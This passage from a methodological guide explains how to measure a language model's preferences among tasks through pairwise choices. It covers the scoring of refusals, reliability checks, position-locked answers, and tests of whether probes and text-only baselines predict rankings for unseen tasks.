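| Treatment of the 30 refusals | Harmful task's win rate | Bradley-Terry score relative to the ordinary tasks |
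|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 4 of 10 = 40% | −0.41 |
| Count them as ties | 19 of 40 = 47.5% | −0.10 |
| Count them as losses | 4 of 40 = 10% | −2.20 |

Leaving refusals out makes the harmful task's score too high, so the task looks only slightly unpopular. The score is noisier too, because it is based on 10 comparisons instead of 40. The ordinary tasks also get no credit when the model refuses the task they were paired with.

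Counting a refusal as a loss for the harmful task makes sense when the model clearly objects to that task, but not when both tasks are harmful or when the model objects to the question itself, for instance by answering that it has no preferences. When the prompt asks the model to do the task it chooses, the model may name the harmful task and then decline to do it, or open with a refusal that the judging model misclassifies as a start on the task.

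The researcher should record refusals as a separate kind of answer, with the reason if the model gives one, and fit the ranking with more than one way of scoring them. If the order of the ordinary tasks barely changes, refusals are a problem only at the bottom of the ranking. The researcher has to score refusals the same way for fitted and held-out tasks. Otherwise a rule could appear to fail on unseen harmful tasks only because they were scored differently.

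### Measuring reliability

Sending the same prompt twice at temperature 0, where the model always produces its most probable next word, is the easiest way to repeat a measurement but also the least informative. The answers should be identical, and if they are, that shows only that the software is repeatable. The ranking could still change completely with a different set of pairs or with the options swapped.

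Temperature 0 also hides how strong a choice is. A model that gives A a probability of 51% and one that gives it 99% will both answer A every time. At temperature 1, the proportion of A answers reflects the difference. Mazeika and colleagues compared temperature settings for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini and found mean scores correlated above 0.99. For GPT-4o, the number of samples per question mattered more than temperature.

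A useful reliability test changes everything that ought not to matter while keeping the tasks and the wording fixed:

1. Draw a new random set of starting pairs for the second run, and let the sampling method choose later pairs from that run's own results.
2. Show each pair in both orders, and shuffle the sequence of questions again.
3. Sample fresh answers at a temperature above 0.
4. Fit the scores separately, without using the first run's scores as a starting point or filling gaps with its answers.
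5. Correlate the two sets of scores, and give the rank correlation as well.

The correlation ignores differences in scale, which is convenient because adding the same number to every Bradley-Terry score leaves all its predictions unchanged.

If the budget doesn't allow a second run, the researcher can divide the pairs at random into two halves, fit a ranking to each, and correlate the two rankings. The halves must not share any pairs, because an oddity in a shared pair would affect both rankings and look like reliability. Each ranking uses only half the data, so the correlation understates the reliability of the full ranking. The Spearman-Brown formula corrects for this by converting a correlation of r between the halves into an estimate of 2r / (1 + r) for the full set, so 0.80 becomes 0.89.

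Harmful tasks can inflate this correlation too, so the researcher should calculate it again without them, and separately for the held-out tasks.

Reliability also limits how strongly any rule's predictions can be expected to correlate with the measured scores. If those scores have a reliability of 0.81 and their errors are random, even predictions that matched every true score would correlate with them at only about √0.81 = 0.90. A correlation of 0.75 on unseen tasks is therefore much more impressive when the expected maximum is 0.80 than when it is 0.98.

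### Utility Engineering

*Utility Engineering* applied these methods to 500 outcomes and 23 models, 18 of them open-source. Mazeika and colleagues described each outcome in a sentence, such as "You receive a kayak" or "An asteroid impacts Earth causing global devastation." A few outcomes resemble tasks, including spending three hours making an infographic on the history of mathematics. The researchers told the model that the two options described observations about the state of the world, asked which implied state it would prefer, and allowed only A or B as an answer.

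They asked about each sampled pair ten times in each order and fitted a Thurstone model, which gives every outcome a mean and a variance. They measured accuracy as the share of held-out comparisons in which the fitted scores predicted the language model's more frequent choice. GPT-4o reached 92.0%. Across models, accuracy had a correlation of about 0.76 with scores on MMLU, an exam benchmark used here to measure general ability.

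They also drew random sets of three outcomes and measured how often a model's choices formed a cycle. The rate fell as models got larger, to below 1% in the largest ones. If the logarithm is base 10, GPT-4o's logged value of −1.61 is about 2.5%, so not every strong model is below 1%.

Low cycle rates are easier to achieve with a varied pool. Most people would also choose consistently among an asteroid impact, a kayak and a fall in global poverty. A pool of 500 debugging requests would contain far more near-ties, where inconsistent choices are more likely, so we shouldn't expect a task ranking to match these figures.

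The results are good evidence that one ordering can summarise a large model's choices among these 500 outcomes. They support claim 2 from the first section, but they don't support any claim about outcomes outside this set.

Two parts of the study come closer to testing new items. In one, Mazeika and colleagues used linear probes, like those of Gilg and colleagues, which approached the accuracy of the directly fitted scores in the larger models. But Mazeika and colleagues trained their probes on the same preference data, and the accuracy they report doesn't show that a probe could place an outcome missing from the list.

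The other part is an experiment in changing a model's preferences, and according to the abstract, the change generalises to new scenarios. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to match the votes of a simulated citizens' assembly, and its agreement with the assembly on test questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. The 12,746 questions came from 373 outcomes, with 80% used for training and 20% for testing. If the questions were divided at random, each outcome appeared in about 55 training questions on average, and most test questions were new pairings of outcomes the model had seen in training.

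Mazeika and colleagues also point to a plot that shows reduced political bias on a list of US policies. This would be better evidence of generalisation if those policies were not among the 373 outcomes, but the plot does not measure accuracy on unseen items.

### Is a utility function too easy to fit?

An older debate in AI safety raises doubts about what fitting a utility function can show. *What are we assuming about utility functions?* traces one version to Rohin Shah, who pointed out in his writing on value learning that almost anything can trivially be described as maximising some utility function. If a robot twitches at random, one can define a function that gives the highest value to exactly those twitches. That function fits the observed twitches perfectly but can't predict later ones.

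The objection to rankings is that a researcher can always find numbers that fit a fixed set of choices reasonably well. *Utility Engineering* uses 1,000 numbers for each model, a mean and a variance for each of the 500 outcomes.

The best answer from Mazeika and colleagues is that their scores could have failed to fit the choices. Each outcome has one mean and one variance, which are used in every pair that contains it, so random choices are very unlikely to fit. Ten tasks make 45 pairs, so there are 2^45 possible patterns of choice, or about 35 trillion. Only 10!, or about 3.6 million, match an ordering of the ten tasks. A random pattern therefore has about a one in ten million chance of fitting an ordering perfectly.

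They also ran the procedure on a simulated model that answered A or B at random. The scores fitted to its answers predicted 50.3% of held-out comparisons, compared with 92.0% for GPT-4o. This answers the objection that the scores would fit any set of choices. The robot's function can't be tested this way, because it is defined only for twitches that have already happened. The section on negative controls covers the cycle rate of random choices.

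Random answers are a weak baseline, though, because a model would also do very well on held-out comparisons if it always preferred the outcome whose first letter came earlier in the alphabet, or always chose the longer description.

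## Checking whether the model is answering by position

Always answering A is an even simpler rule than always choosing the longer description, because a model can follow it without reading the tasks. Depending on how the researcher presents the pairs, a model that does this will appear to have either a perfect ranking or no preferences.

### Two opposite failures

Suppose a researcher lists four tasks (metaphors, explanation, recommendation, sorting) and compares them in pairs, always showing the earlier one as option A. A model that always answers A will reproduce the list as its ranking, and its choices will contain no cycles.

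If the researcher shows every pair equally often in both orders and averages the results, the same model chooses each task half the time. All four tasks get the same score, and the model looks indifferent. Giving the same letter regardless of which task it labels is called position lock. The table compares position lock with other behaviours, using invented numbers for one pair shown ten times in each order.

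| Behaviour | Chose metaphors when shown first | Chose metaphors when shown second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers metaphors | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 90% |
| Indifferent | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 50% |
| Locked on A | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 50% |
| Prefers metaphors, leans towards A | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 80% |

The average is the same for the indifferent model and the locked one, so only the separate counts can tell them apart.

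Counterbalancing prevents a position lock from creating a false preference, since a lock pulls every pair towards 50%. For example, a lock can't explain how Gilg and colleagues moved Gemma's choices from about 1% to about 99%. They ran every pair in both orders and pushed the tasks in both positions, so a locked model would have stayed at 50%.

Showing each pair once, in a random order, takes half as many prompts as showing it in both orders, but it doesn't reveal whether the model is answering by position. If the model answers A when the metaphor task comes first, it may prefer that task or it may always answer A, and the researcher never sees its answer with the tasks swapped. If the model always answers A, the random order decides which task wins, so the ranking is random too. If the researcher reuses those orders in a second run, the random ranking will repeat perfectly.

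If the tasks in each pair are shown in random order, the overall share of A answers should be near 50%, so 85% would be a clear warning. A share of 50% doesn't rule out answering by position, though, because the model may always answer A for some pairs and B for others, whichever order the tasks are in.

### Eighteen dilemmas and nine models

In *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, Won, Jang and Kim (2026) measured position lock in nine models in July 2026. They wrote 18 dilemmas with no right answer, such as confidentiality versus care or tradition versus innovation. Each model answered every dilemma in Korean with a single letter, 20 times for each order of the two options, or 40 times in total.

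They calculated two figures for each model. The lock fraction is the share of dilemmas on which the model's majority letter was the same in both orders. The extremity index measures how firmly the model takes sides. It is twice the distance between 0.5 and the share of answers favouring one side, averaged across dilemmas. A model that always takes the same side on each dilemma scores 1, and one that always splits evenly scores 0.

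| Model | Locked dilemmas, of 18 | Extremity |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 18 | 0.06 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 11 | 0.34 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4 | 0.78 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 3 | 0.79 |
| Grok-3 | 2 | 0.79 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1 | 0.77 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 1 | 0.80 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 0.95 |

On one dilemma about fairness, Opus 4.8 answered B all 40 times, so its average was exactly 50%.

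The two columns correlate at −0.986, but Won and colleagues warn that this largely follows from how the index is calculated. A locked dilemma has an average near 50% and adds almost nothing to the index. Opus 4.8 was locked on 11 of 18 dilemmas, so it could hardly score above 7/18, or 0.39, however firmly it chose on the other seven. The index for the unlocked dilemmas alone is more informative. It was 0.62 for Opus 4.8 and 0.87 for Sonnet 5, so both models chose more firmly on those dilemmas than their overall scores suggest.

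Won and colleagues designed these value dilemmas so that no rule would settle them. Pairs of ordinary tasks may have more clear winners and therefore fewer locks. In a small extra test with eight choices of taste, such as a name for a café, Opus 4.8 had an extremity of only 0.03. Won and colleagues didn't measure the lock there, so they can't tell whether the model was locked or had no favourites.

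### How many locks chance produces

An indifferent model will also look locked on some pairs. Suppose it answers A or B with equal probability, 20 times in each order. The probability of a ten–ten tie in one order is

C(20, 10) / 2²⁰ = 184,756 / 1,048,576 = 0.176

The other 0.824 divides equally between the letters, so each has a 0.412 chance of a majority. The probability that the same letter wins in both orders is

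2 × 0.412² = 0.339

An indifferent model would look locked on about six of the 18 dilemmas by chance, with a standard deviation of 2. DeepSeek looked locked on all 18, far above that level. Opus 4.8 looked locked on 11, which is also above chance, since an indifferent model would reach 11 or more only about 1.7% of the time. Sonnet 5 looked locked on nine, which is not clearly above chance because an indifferent model would reach nine or more about 12% of the time. Won and colleagues leave its case undetermined.

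The floor changes with the number of answers per order. With ten, ties are more common and the floor falls to 0.284, while with any odd number ties are impossible and it is 0.5. The floor also applies only to a model that is completely indifferent between the tasks. If a model chooses one task 70% of the time regardless of order, the chance of a false lock with 20 answers per order is about 3%. A model with mostly clear preferences can therefore have real locks even when its lock fraction is well below 0.339.

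The majority letter is also the same for an 11–9 split as for a 20–0 split. Won and colleagues suggest an exact test on each item's letters instead, which can be done by counting the A answers across both orders. Without a position effect, a model that chooses a task 70% of the time answers A in 70% of trials in one order and 30% in the other, so on average half of its 40 answers are A. The same holds for any strength of preference. An indifferent model gives 27 or more A answers, or 13 or fewer, about 4% of the time, and a model with a preference does so less often. Among 3,000 pairs, this test could still flag more than 100 by chance, so the researcher should compare the number flagged with the number expected by chance.

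### Access, reasoning and language

Won and colleagues repeated the test on the three most locked models, changing how they accessed them. The Claude models had first answered through Claude Code, Anthropic's command-line program, and DeepSeek through an agent program that allowed little reasoning. The researchers then used each provider's API, which lets software send prompts directly to the model, and finally the API with reasoning enabled. Each cell gives the lock fraction, then the extremity.

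| Model | Original program | API | API with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.61, 0.34 | 0.39, 0.66 | 0.22, 0.64 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.50, 0.48 | 0.28, 0.79 | 0.17, 0.67 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 1.00, 0.06 | No answers without reasoning | 0.22, 0.63 |

For the Claude models, reasoning was off in both of the first two columns, so the first drop came from changing the program, and only the second could be due to reasoning. For Opus 4.8, the second drop was three dilemmas, and even at the highest effort setting the model reasoned before only 127 of its 720 answers. These results show that the lock depends on how the researcher reaches the model, but they are weaker evidence that reasoning removes it.

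A later test on Claude Opus 5 doesn't show whether reasoning reduces position locking. Raising the effort setting increased the share of answers with reasoning from 0% to 21.8%, and the lock fraction didn't change. But the model was locked on at most one dilemma at every setting, so there was almost no locking to reduce.

Language mattered as well. When eight of the models answered English translations, the share of answers favouring a given side moved by about 0.20 on average, and each model changed sides on two to six dilemmas. Opus 4.8's extremity rose from 0.66 to 0.82. In a separate comparison, it reasoned before 562 of 720 answers in English and 150 of 717 in Korean. Won and colleagues don't give lock fractions for the translated set, so it is unclear how much of the change came from locks. A researcher who moves a task ranking to another language or program should check for position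 again. (The section on varying the format covers other changes.)

Won and colleagues claim only that the low scores in the first column can't show that a model is neutral. They don't treat the answers given with reasoning as the models' true values.

### Position bias in other models

The evidence on current models is mixed. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, gave models exam questions with four options and moved the correct answer through all four positions. When the models answered directly in English, accuracy ranged across positions by 15.3 percentage points for the small Qwen3-1.7B, 8.1 for DeepSeek-V4 and 3.6 for GPT-5.2. Asking DeepSeek-V4 to reason step by step cut its range to 1.5 points, but GPT-5.2's range was 20.8 points when the same request was made in Chinese. Li and colleagues conclude that models with extended reasoning are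 almost immune to position bias.

Tests on exam questions probably understate how much position affects task rankings. Position is more likely to decide the choice when a model has no clear preference between two tasks than when it can identify a correct answer.

Position effects are larger in studies without a known right answer. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) re-analyses choices between pairs of texts by older models, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.1 70B. Across 27 runs, the share of choices for the first text ranged from 11% to 92%. GPT-3.5 chose the first text 11% of the time in one run and 49% in another run of the same comparison on the same day, so the bias can change between runs.

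*Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (2026) found that Qwen3.5-9B answered yes to essentially every item, which made it look neutral about stereotypes on average. It also reports a case where reasoning created a position preference, and switching reasoning off reversed its direction.

By contrast, *CCD-Bench* (2025) found negligible position effects when 17 models chose among ten responses to cultural dilemmas. But that analysis pooled all the models, so one model's preference for early options could have cancelled out another's preference for late ones.

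### Recording choices by order

For every answer, the researcher should save the order of the tasks, the letter and the full text of the response. The full text is needed because the parser, the software that reads the letter from the response, can create a lock. Won and colleagues first used a parser that accepted an A or B anywhere in a response. On one dilemma, Haiku 4.5 refused or hedged in 26 of 40 draws, and the parser made the model look locked by taking letters from those responses. A stricter parser that accepted only responses beginning with A or B removed that lock but exposed one on another dilemma.

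After recording the choices by order, the researcher can report the lock fraction, the number of answers per order, and the chance floor beside the ranking. Pairs that include unseen tasks need a separate lock fraction. Otherwise, a prediction rule may seem to fail on pairs where the model was only answering by position.

Option A usually comes first, so a model that keeps choosing A could be following either the letter or the position. *GYROval* (2026) describes the question as disputed and cites evidence that the letter matters more. Printing option B first in half the trials would separate the two effects. Chawla and colleagues gave the items random labels and showed every pair in both orders. Cycles remained even when they analysed each wording and order separately, so position bias doesn't explain all inconsistent choices.

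### Fitting a position term

A position term, b, lets the researcher estimate the model's preferences and its position bias together. For tasks X and Y, the Bradley-Terry model becomes

P(X over Y, X shown first) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_X − s_Y + b))

P(X over Y, X shown second) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_X − s_Y − b))

A positive b means the model favours the first option. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* credits Davidson and Beaver with proposing this extension in 1977 and compares it to home advantage in sport.

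Suppose a model chooses X 90% of the time when X comes first and 50% when it comes second. The log odds of choosing X are then 2.20 and 0. Half their sum is the preference, s_X − s_Y = 1.10, and half their difference is the position effect, b = 1.10. Without the position effect, the model would choose X 75% of the time. Averaging the two observed rates gives 70%, which corresponds to an s_X − s_Y of only 0.85.

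Averaging therefore makes preferences look weaker than they are. *OSCAR* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) shows that it multiplies small differences by about 1 − D², where D is the share of first-option choices minus the share of second-option choices when the options are equally attractive. In the example, D is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5, so the factor is 0.75. If a model picks the first of two equal options 90% of the time, D is 0.8 and about 36% of the difference remains.

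If b is the same for every pair, averaging shouldn't reverse the order of the tasks, but it makes close tasks harder to separate. Liu and colleagues found that adding position terms reduced the error in predicting held-out judgements by 14% to 23% across four datasets, though the language models they studied were judging the quality of answers, not choosing tasks.

Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026) prove in *DIAL* that the fit can sometimes estimate b even if each pair appears in only one order. Suppose a model answers A 90% of the time for every pair in the fixed list of four tasks. If real preferences caused this, a model that chose metaphors over explanation and explanation over recommendation 90% of the time would choose metaphors over recommendation about 99% of the time. A constant 90% fits a position effect better. But this method assumes that b is the same for all pairs, so it can't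 identify locked pairs. It also fails if the model answers A every time, because the best-fitting b is then infinite.

### Locks between tasks the model likes equally

The formula also implies that if b is positive, the model favours the first option in both orders whenever the tasks' scores differ by less than b. Even a moderate position bias therefore produces locks between tasks with similar scores.

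Mazeika and colleagues argue that models forced to choose express indifference by always picking the same letter. GPT-4o answered A in both orders when offered $3,000 or a car. It chose the money in both orders when the sum was $10,000, and the car in both orders when the sum was $1,000. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026), twelve models chose between investments, and changes in presentation altered their choices mainly when the options were close in value.

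Mazeika and colleagues also found that averaging both orders predicts held-out choices much better than using one order. But averaging would help in the same way if the lock were an ordinary bias, so the improvement doesn't show that the model uses the letter to express indifference. Indifference also doesn't easily explain why Opus 4.8 showed clearer preferences when Won and colleagues changed only the program.

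A researcher can test this for a task ranking by making one of the locked tasks clearly more or less attractive, as with the money and the car. If the model then chooses the same task in both orders, the original pair was probably close to a tie. If it still gives the same letter in both orders, even when other comparisons rank the two tasks far apart, its answers to that pair don't reflect its preferences.

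### Deciding what to do with locked pairs

The researcher should choose a rule for locked pairs before seeing the ranking. The best default is to keep these pairs and fit a position term, because they are still evidence that the two tasks are close. Counting them as ties is simpler and has nearly the same effect as averaging. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026), which compares candidate solutions to problems, picks a winner at random when the two orders disagree. A random choice would only add noise to a ranking, which doesn't need a winner from every pair as a tournament does.

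Dropping locked pairs is risky because many of them are near-ties, so without them the model looks more decisive and the held-out comparisons become easier to predict. Fitting the ranking a second time without them is still useful to see whether the order changes. If most of a task's comparisons are locked, even against tasks far from it in the ranking, the researcher should treat its score as unmeasured, or ask again through another program or with reasoning enabled.

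*The Tasteful Agent* (2026) tests models on two-choice questions and counts an answer as correct only if the model is right with the options in both orders, so a model that always picks the same position scores 0%. Random guessing scores 25%. Researchers could score predictions about unseen tasks the same way, but they should also report the ordinary score, because a rule that correctly predicts a near-tie would often fail the stricter test.

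## Predicting unseen tasks and ruling out simple cues in their text

Once position no longer distorts the scores, a researcher can test claim 4 from the first section, that a rule fitted on some tasks predicts where the model ranks others. Even if the predictions correlate highly with the model's actual rankings, the rule may depend on something very simple, such as whether a request is harmful.

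### From fitted tasks to a frozen rule

The test has six steps:

1. Collect choices between the fitted tasks only, and fit a utility score to each task.
2. Describe every task, fitted or unseen, by numbers that don't depend on the model's choices.
3. Use the fitted tasks to find a rule that turns those numbers into scores.
4. Freeze the rule and save its predictions for the unseen tasks.
5. Have the model choose between unseen tasks in a separate run, and fit their scores independently of the first run.
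6. Correlate the predicted scores with the measured ones, and count how many choices the predictions get right.

Saving the predictions before step 5 matters because a researcher who has seen the results can usually find a reason to adjust the rule or drop a task that doesn't fit it.

The numbers in step 2 can come from several places. The table uses the diabetes meal plan from earlier sections as the unseen task.

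| Basis of the rule | Prediction for the meal plan |
|---|---|
| Kind of task | The average score of the fitted planning tasks |
| Rated attributes | A weighted sum of ratings for difficulty, harmfulness and so on |
| Text embedding | A weighted sum of the numbers that a separate text encoder produces for the request |
| Internal activations | A weighted sum of numbers inside the model itself as it processes the request |

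A rule based on kinds gives every planning task the same score, so it can't order them. The other three can.

Activations need some care because there are so many of them. At one layer of Gemma-3-27B, each position in the text has 5,376 numbers. With 4,000 fitted tasks, there are more weights to set than scores to match, so some set of weights will generally reproduce every fitted score exactly, noise included. Such a rule would probably do badly on new tasks. Ridge regression avoids this by penalising large weights. It minimises

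Σ (measured score − predicted score)² + α Σ (weight)²

where a larger α gives smaller weights. The researcher tries several values of α on validation tasks, which are separate from both the tasks that set the weights and the unseen tasks, and keeps the value that predicts best.

The two runs produce scores with different zero points, and a correlation does not account for this difference. The correlation could be high even if the model's preference for every unseen task were weaker than the rule implies. The linking pairs between fitted and unseen tasks can reveal such a shift.

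### Gilg and colleagues' test

Gilg and colleagues, whose linear probes the first section introduced, provide the most direct evidence on unseen tasks. They took 6,000 single-message tasks from five public datasets and used 4,000 to set the probe's weights, 1,000 to choose α, and the remaining 1,000 for testing, though one appendix gives the test pool as 4,000. They scored the test tasks in an independent run, so a chance error in that run could not also have shaped the probe.

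The activations come from the model processing one task on its own, so the probe scores each task without comparing it with another. The pairwise choices serve only to produce the scores that the probe has to match.

For the test on unseen topics, Gilg and colleagues sorted the tasks into 14 topics and left out one at a time. They then pooled all the predictions and calculated a single correlation.

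| Model | Unseen tasks, familiar topics | Unseen tasks, left-out topics |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.867 | 0.834 |
| Qwen-3.5-122B | 0.943 | 0.872 |

These correlations are strong. Squaring them gives the share of the variation in measured scores that a linear rule accounts for, which is 75% for Gemma on familiar topics and 89% for Qwen. Sampling error is small, since with 1,000 test tasks a 95% interval around a correlation of 0.867 runs from about 0.85 to 0.88. The penalty α also made little difference. Gemma's correlation on the validation tasks stayed between 0.862 and 0.870 when Gilg and colleagues varied α by a factor of more than 20.

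The left-out topics are a harder test, but they are imperfectly separated from the rest. A language model assigned the topics, and a second model agreed with it on 88.2% of the tasks that both had placed under shared labels, so some tasks near the boundary of a left-out topic will have stayed in the fit under another topic's label. Harmful requests, security and legal questions, and attempts to manipulate the model are also separate topics, so when one is left out, similar tasks remain in the others.

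Another experiment shows why familiar topics are too easy a test. Gilg and colleagues fitted a probe to Gemma's activations, removed the direction it used, fitted a new probe to what was left, and repeated the process. The later probes predicted almost as well as the first on familiar topics, but on left-out topics the correlation fell sharply after the first removal. They conclude that the later directions encode features tied to particular topics. A researcher who tested only on familiar topics could have picked one of the later probes without noticing that it predicts poorly on new ones.

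*Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, an earlier report from the same project, used a larger pool. It fitted a probe for Gemma on 10,000 tasks, then measured 4,000 new tasks in a second round, using half to choose α and half for testing. The correlations were 0.86 on familiar topics and 0.82 on left-out ones, close to the later results from the 6,000-task pool. Both pools come from the same project and the same five datasets, so the agreement is weaker evidence than a replication by another group with other tasks. The earlier report also repeated the procedure on OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and got 0.915 at the best layer. That figure is slightly optimistic because the report picked the best of several layers by its held-out score.

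### Dropping one source of tasks

A task's score could depend on which other tasks are in the pool. To check this, Gilg and colleagues removed each dataset in turn from Gemma's fitted tasks, along with every comparison involving it. They refitted the scores and the probe, then compared both with the originals. In the last column, 1 means the new probe points in the same direction as the old one, and 0 means the two are unrelated.

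| Dropped source | What it contains | Approximate share of fitted tasks | Correlation of old and new scores | Similarity of probe directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | Real messages to ChatGPT | 25% | 0.945 | 0.830 |
| Alpaca | Short instructions and questions | 25% | 0.931 | 0.705 |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 25% | 0.935 | 0.748 |
| STRESS-TEST | Requests that put values in conflict | 15% | 0.974 | 0.801 |
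| BailBench | Harmful requests and others that provoke refusals | 10% | 0.990 | 0.959 |

Dropping a source changes the scores of the remaining tasks only a little, so the ranking doesn't seem to depend much on the mix of tasks. But the correlations between the old and new scores are high partly because the refits reuse stored comparisons. If the model had flipped a coin for every answer and each task's score were its share of wins, dropping a quarter of the tasks would remove about a quarter of each remaining task's comparisons. The other three quarters would count towards both the old score and the new one, so the two would still correlate at about √0.75 = 0.87. Dropping a tenth would give about √0.9 = 0.95. The observed correlations of 0.931 to 0.990 are therefore weak evidence that the ranking would repeat with fresh answers.

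The refits also don't predict any unseen tasks, since their correlations cover only the tasks that remained. A stronger test would fit the rule on four sources, freeze it, and predict the scores of the fifth. This would cover the "new source" degree of novelty from the section on assembling tasks. With these five datasets, the MATH result would be especially informative, because a rule fitted without any competition problems would have to predict scores for a quarter of the pool. The results should include a correlation within the dropped source as well as one across the whole pool.

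### Predicting a choice and explaining it

An accurate probe shows that the ranking is predictable from the model's activations. It doesn't show that the model uses those activations to choose. In the steering experiments by Gilg and colleagues that the first section described, the better predictor had much less effect:

| Model | Probe's correlation at the steered layer | Change in choice rate from steering |
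|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.874 | 0.94 |
| Qwen-3.5-122B | 0.946 | 0.06 |

The Qwen result comes from a pilot with only ten pairs of tasks. Gilg and colleagues also note that steering along a single direction is known to work less well in models of Qwen's type, which use only some of their parts to process each piece of text. The result is still a clear case of good prediction without demonstrated control.

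Another result complicates the steering figure for Gemma. Deleting the probe's direction from its activations left 98% to 99% of its choices unchanged, whereas deleting a random direction left between 75% and 96% unchanged. Gilg and colleagues say the simplest explanation is that the choice depends on many directions, so the model can still choose without this one. They acknowledge that deleting one direction out of 5,376 may be too small a change to test whether the direction matters.

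A commenter on *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* suggested that the probe might detect which text the model is likely to take up next, rather than what it values. The author replied that the probe works from a single task, so it can't be comparing two options. That is correct, but it doesn't rule out the commenter's explanation, because some tasks may be easier to continue than others even when the model processes them alone.

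None of this weakens the probe as a test of claim 4, which requires a rule to predict the model's choices, not to explain them. (The section on varying the format covers how the probe behaves when the model takes on another persona.)

### The ceiling that noise sets

Random error in the measured scores limits even a perfect rule, to about 0.90 in the earlier example with a reliability of 0.81. To derive that limit, suppose each task has a true score t, the average it would get over endless runs with the same elicitation format. Two runs then measure

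x₁ = t + e₁ and x₂ = t + e₂

where e₁ and e₂ are errors. Let T be the variance of the true scores across tasks and E the variance of the errors, which is the same in both runs. If the errors are independent of each other and of the true scores, the runs share only t, so their covariance is T. Each run has a variance of T + E, which gives

correlation between runs = T / (T + E)

A perfect rule would predict t exactly. Its covariance with one run is also T, but its own variance is T rather than T + E, so

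correlation of a perfect rule with one run = T / √(T × (T + E)) = √(T / (T + E))

The ceiling is therefore the square root of the correlation between runs. In *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, scores from three repeat runs with different random seeds correlated at 0.94 with the original scores, so the ceiling is √0.94, or about 0.97.

Dividing a result by its ceiling estimates how well the rule would predict the true scores. The earlier report's 0.86 becomes 0.89, and its 0.82 on left-out topics becomes 0.85. Noise therefore explains only a small part of the shortfall from 1. Most of the shortfall comes from patterns in the model's ranking that repeat from run to run but that the probe doesn't capture.

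Pairwise accuracy also has a maximum below 100%, because even scores fitted directly to the choices don't match all of them. In the earlier report, the author estimated this maximum at about 87%, and the probe predicted 77% of choices correctly. Random guessing gets 50%, so the probe gained 27 of the roughly 37 percentage points available above chance.

A ceiling applies only to the model, task pool and number of comparisons that produced it. The 0.94 ceiling comes from Gemma, with about 15 comparisons per task, so it doesn't apply to Qwen. The formula can still give a lower limit on Qwen's reliability. If Qwen's probe reached 0.943 without any leakage, two Qwen runs should correlate at 0.943² = 0.89 or more.

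If a rule scores clearly above its ceiling, the researcher should suspect leakage. The most likely cause is that some of the same answers influenced both the rule and the test scores, so errors in one match errors in the other. The formula can't detect a bias present in every run, such as the spreadsheet order in the first section, because the bias becomes part of the "true" score.

### The dispute over the text-only baseline

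When a model processes a maths problem, its activations might reflect how strongly it favours that problem, or only that the problem is maths, which happens to rank high. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* tried to separate these explanations with a text-only baseline, a predictor that uses the task's text but not the model's internal states. The baseline turned each task into numbers with a small text encoder, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, then fitted a weighted sum of those numbers to the same utility scores. The paper also tried activations from the pre-trained version of Gemma, which had not yet been trained as an assistant.

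| Source of the numbers | Correlation on left-out topics |
|---|---|
| Gemma, trained as an assistant | 0.82 |
| Gemma, pre-trained only | 0.63 |
| Small text encoder | 0.35 |

The author concluded that a task's meaning explains some of the ranking but not most of it.

A commenter objected that an encoder with 22 million parameters wasn't a fair baseline and suggested Qwen3-Embedding-8B, which is about 360 times larger. The author agreed and reported that the larger encoder performed almost as well as the pre-trained model. If that means a correlation of around 0.6, more than half of the original gap between Gemma and the text-only baseline came from using a weak encoder.

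Gilg and colleagues use the larger encoder. Their probe still does better than the encoder for both models, and by a wider margin on left-out topics. They show the encoder's scores only in a chart, but OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a software vendor's summary of the study, lists them as 0.73 on familiar topics and 0.56 on left-out topics for Gemma, and 0.89 and 0.71 for Qwen. On those figures, the probe's lead would grow from 0.14 to 0.27 for Gemma and from 0.05 to 0.16 for Qwen. The summary's probe scores match the study's, but its encoder scores are second-hand and should be treated as provisional.

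The remaining gap has different implications for different claims. A successful text-only rule supports claim 4 because it predicts the model's choices on unseen tasks, even without access to the model's activations. It challenges only the further claim that the activations contain special information about preference.

A text-only baseline can't settle even that further claim. The model's only input is the text, so in principle a good enough encoder could predict the ranking as well as the model's activations do. The gap between the two shows how much easier it is to extract the ranking from the activations than from a particular encoder. Gilg and colleagues also acknowledge that their encoder baseline may not be purely descriptive, because they fitted it to the model's utility scores. In one test, the baseline separated harmful from benign tasks better than the probe did.

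The comparison between the two versions of Gemma has a similar weakness, because the author took the activations from different places. The author used the end of the task's text for the pre-trained model and a marker at the start of the model's turn for the assistant. In the comments, the author suggested that later training may only teach the model to gather information about the text at that marker. Better predictions would then reflect a better summary of the task rather than a preference.

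A very capable encoder is also the wrong tool for detecting simple cues. If it predicts the ranking well, a researcher can't tell whether it used harmfulness, length or some subtle combination of features, so each simple cue needs its own baseline.

### How two groups can produce a correlation of 0.8

As an invented example, suppose half the tasks in a pool are harmless and half are harmful. The harmless tasks score +2 on average and the harmful ones −2. The model has no preferences within either group, so measured scores within a group differ only by random noise, which has a variance of 1 and is independent in each run.

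The overall mean is 0 and every task's true score is 2 away from it, so the true scores have a variance of 2² = 4. Noise brings the variance of each run to 5. The correlation between runs is

4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8

The correlation between runs is 0 within both the harmless group and the harmful group, even though the ranking as a whole looks fairly reliable.

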